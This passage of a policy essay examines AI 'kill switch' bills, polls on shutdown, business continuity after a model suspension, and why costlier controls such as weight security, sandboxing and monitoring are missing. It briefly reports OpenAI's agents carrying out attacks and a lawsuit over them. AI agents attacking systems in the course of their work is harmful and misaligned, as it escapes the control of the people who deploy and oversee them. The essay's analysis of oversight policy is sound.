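Many existing rules for other technology failures would also apply to AI. ISMS.online's *Anthropic's suspension is a wake-up call for AI supplier risk* lists the relevant parts of ISO 27001, an international security standard that many companies adopt voluntarily. They cover leaving a cloud service, identifying critical services, and keeping and regularly testing plans for disruption. Codekeeper's *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI* adds that auditors expect tested continuity plans from firms under two sets of European rules: DORA, which covers banks and other financial companies, and NIS2, which covers essential services such as energy and health care. Both companies sell products that help with such plans, so they have reason to stress the need for them, but the rules predate the June order.

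A company with a good general plan can still be unprepared for this kind of loss, because plans for a technical failure usually assume that the supplier is trying to restore the service, and a supplier under a government order may not be allowed to. According to Gartner, most business contracts did not anticipate that a government might suspend a model. Hospitals have long had procedures for working on paper when their electronic records fail, but these would help only where staff still know how to do the work that AI has taken over. It is unclear how many hospitals and utilities have extended their plans to AI.

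The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would do little to find out whether users are prepared for a shutdown. It leaves backups to officials' discretion, and users would hear of a shutdown only after it was ordered, too late for a hospital without a plan to make one.

### A single switch or a general goal

The most obvious explanation for these gaps is public misunderstanding, with voters picturing a single switch and politicians promising them one. Some evidence supports this explanation. Axios quotes President Trump as saying we "always have something to stop them". Members of Congress have given bills names such as the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Emergency Button Act, and Lieu's office cited the June poll in support of his bill. The complaint by Colgan and colleagues also fits this explanation. Somebody who believes that a working switch already exists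 will argue about who should control it and see no need to ask about backup generators or stolen copies.

The bills' names fit this explanation better than their contents do. The AI Kill Switch Act lists several ways to stop a model, and a California committee recognised that none would work on every copy of an open-weight model. The drafters evidently know there is more than one switch, but they may choose a name that suggests otherwise because it makes the bill easier to promote.

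Voters have not rejected the neglected controls either. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats supported cybersecurity requirements for developers. California still has no minimum standard for protecting model weights, and public opinion is probably not the reason.

Voters may instead want a result and leave the method to experts, just as people want lifts that don't fall without having a view on the brakes. Such a voter could be completely wrong about how shutdown works without doing harm, because she isn't asking for a particular mechanism. The wording of the off-switch question supports this reading, since it didn't mention a mechanism.

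In the RAND survey, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. Sargent and colleagues infer that many Americans have not yet formed clear preferences. That is plausible, but some respondents may have meant that they trusted none of the options, since few people trust the leaders of AI companies. The question also did not separate running a system from overseeing it. Someone might want a company to operate the model and the government to supervise it, but the answers did not clearly include that combination.

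If voters do leave the method to experts, legislators and their advisers are responsible for choosing it well and have little excuse for blaming a badly designed bill on misinformed voters. The view that voters defer to experts seems closer to the evidence than the single-switch view, but pollsters have asked so little about methods that the lack of data could easily be mistaken for public indifference.

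### Incidents, advocates and company resistance

Dramatic incidents may influence which controls are demanded more than voters' beliefs about AI do. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes Lieu's bill as coming days after OpenAI's disclosure. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the governor revived parts of a bill he had vetoed after alarm over rogue AI. In his order, he asks for a wider definition of reportable incidents that would cover the recent ones. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attacks by its agents.

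Advocacy groups help turn this alarm into proposals. The AI Policy Institute had a poll on off switches ready before either of the summer's incidents became public, and several safety groups endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act when it appeared. Groups that had worked on a proposal for years could offer it as soon as legislators wanted one.

But incidents explain the timing better than the choice of control. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, two years before the July attack, and the copy of Lieu's bill on his website dates from before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. Governments also reacted differently to the same news. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. If incidents determined the choice of control, the July attack should have led to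 a bill about sandboxes and monitoring. California came closer to this than Congress did, by asking in its order about independent checks inside laboratories.

Company resistance could explain why the costly controls are missing. A company that hosts its own model can usually switch it off, so requiring this ability costs little. Better isolation and monitoring are expensive. OpenAI expects its new measures to add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training. Security that could withstand the most capable states would take years to build. Companies therefore have more reason to oppose a security standard than an off-switch requirement. While negotiating SB 53, California's legislators dropped independent audits and lowered the maximum fine, but kept the much cheaper requirement that companies describe how they protect their model weights.

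Company resistance best explains the lack of audits and minimum standards, but it explains other gaps less well. SB 53 also lost a disclosure about shutdown that would have cost almost nothing, and companies have little need to lobby against a duty to warn their rivals if no legislator has proposed one. Not all companies resist, either. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the November recommendations, which include independent evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI may prefer voluntary checks to mandatory ones, but both have let in outside assessors without being legally required to.

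### When public opinion changes policy

Research on public opinion helps explain how these accounts fit together. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) summarises studies which found that politicians respond to the public, but that institutions and elites mostly decide the outcome on issues that voters do not consider important. AI was one of those issues around the start of June, when only 6% of voters ranked it among their top two. A legislator could therefore please most voters by supporting an off switch, then leave the details to negotiations that companies and advocacy groups would follow but few voters would.

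Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. California's recent laws follow the same order. In September Newsom signed bills to protect children and workers from AI, and referred the kill switch to a panel of experts. This is roughly what one would expect if voters' worries directly determined policy, but one state's decisions in one month are slight evidence, and the paper's lead author works for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public.

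The issue may soon get more public attention. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom in January, has promised to work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". More attention from voters would make it harder for companies to weaken such a law in private, but it would not ensure that the law covered anything besides shutdown. Somebody would still have to persuade legislators, and perhaps voters, that the other controls matter too.

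Explaining how shutdown works could be tried, but the most similar experiments give little reason to expect a large effect. One varied the abilities of an imaginary assistant called Corion, and the other varied the wording of articles about AI. Neither told people who can stop which copy of a model, so a good explanation of that might work better.

Changing the options offered to voters has affected their answers much more than changing the description of AI. In the June survey, many voters stopped supporting a ban on local data centres once the alternative included safeguards. When voters had to choose between data centres with safeguards and data centres without AI rules, 73% chose the first and 6% the second. A politician who proposed secure weights and isolated tests alongside an off switch would probably keep the support of most voters who now ask only for the switch.
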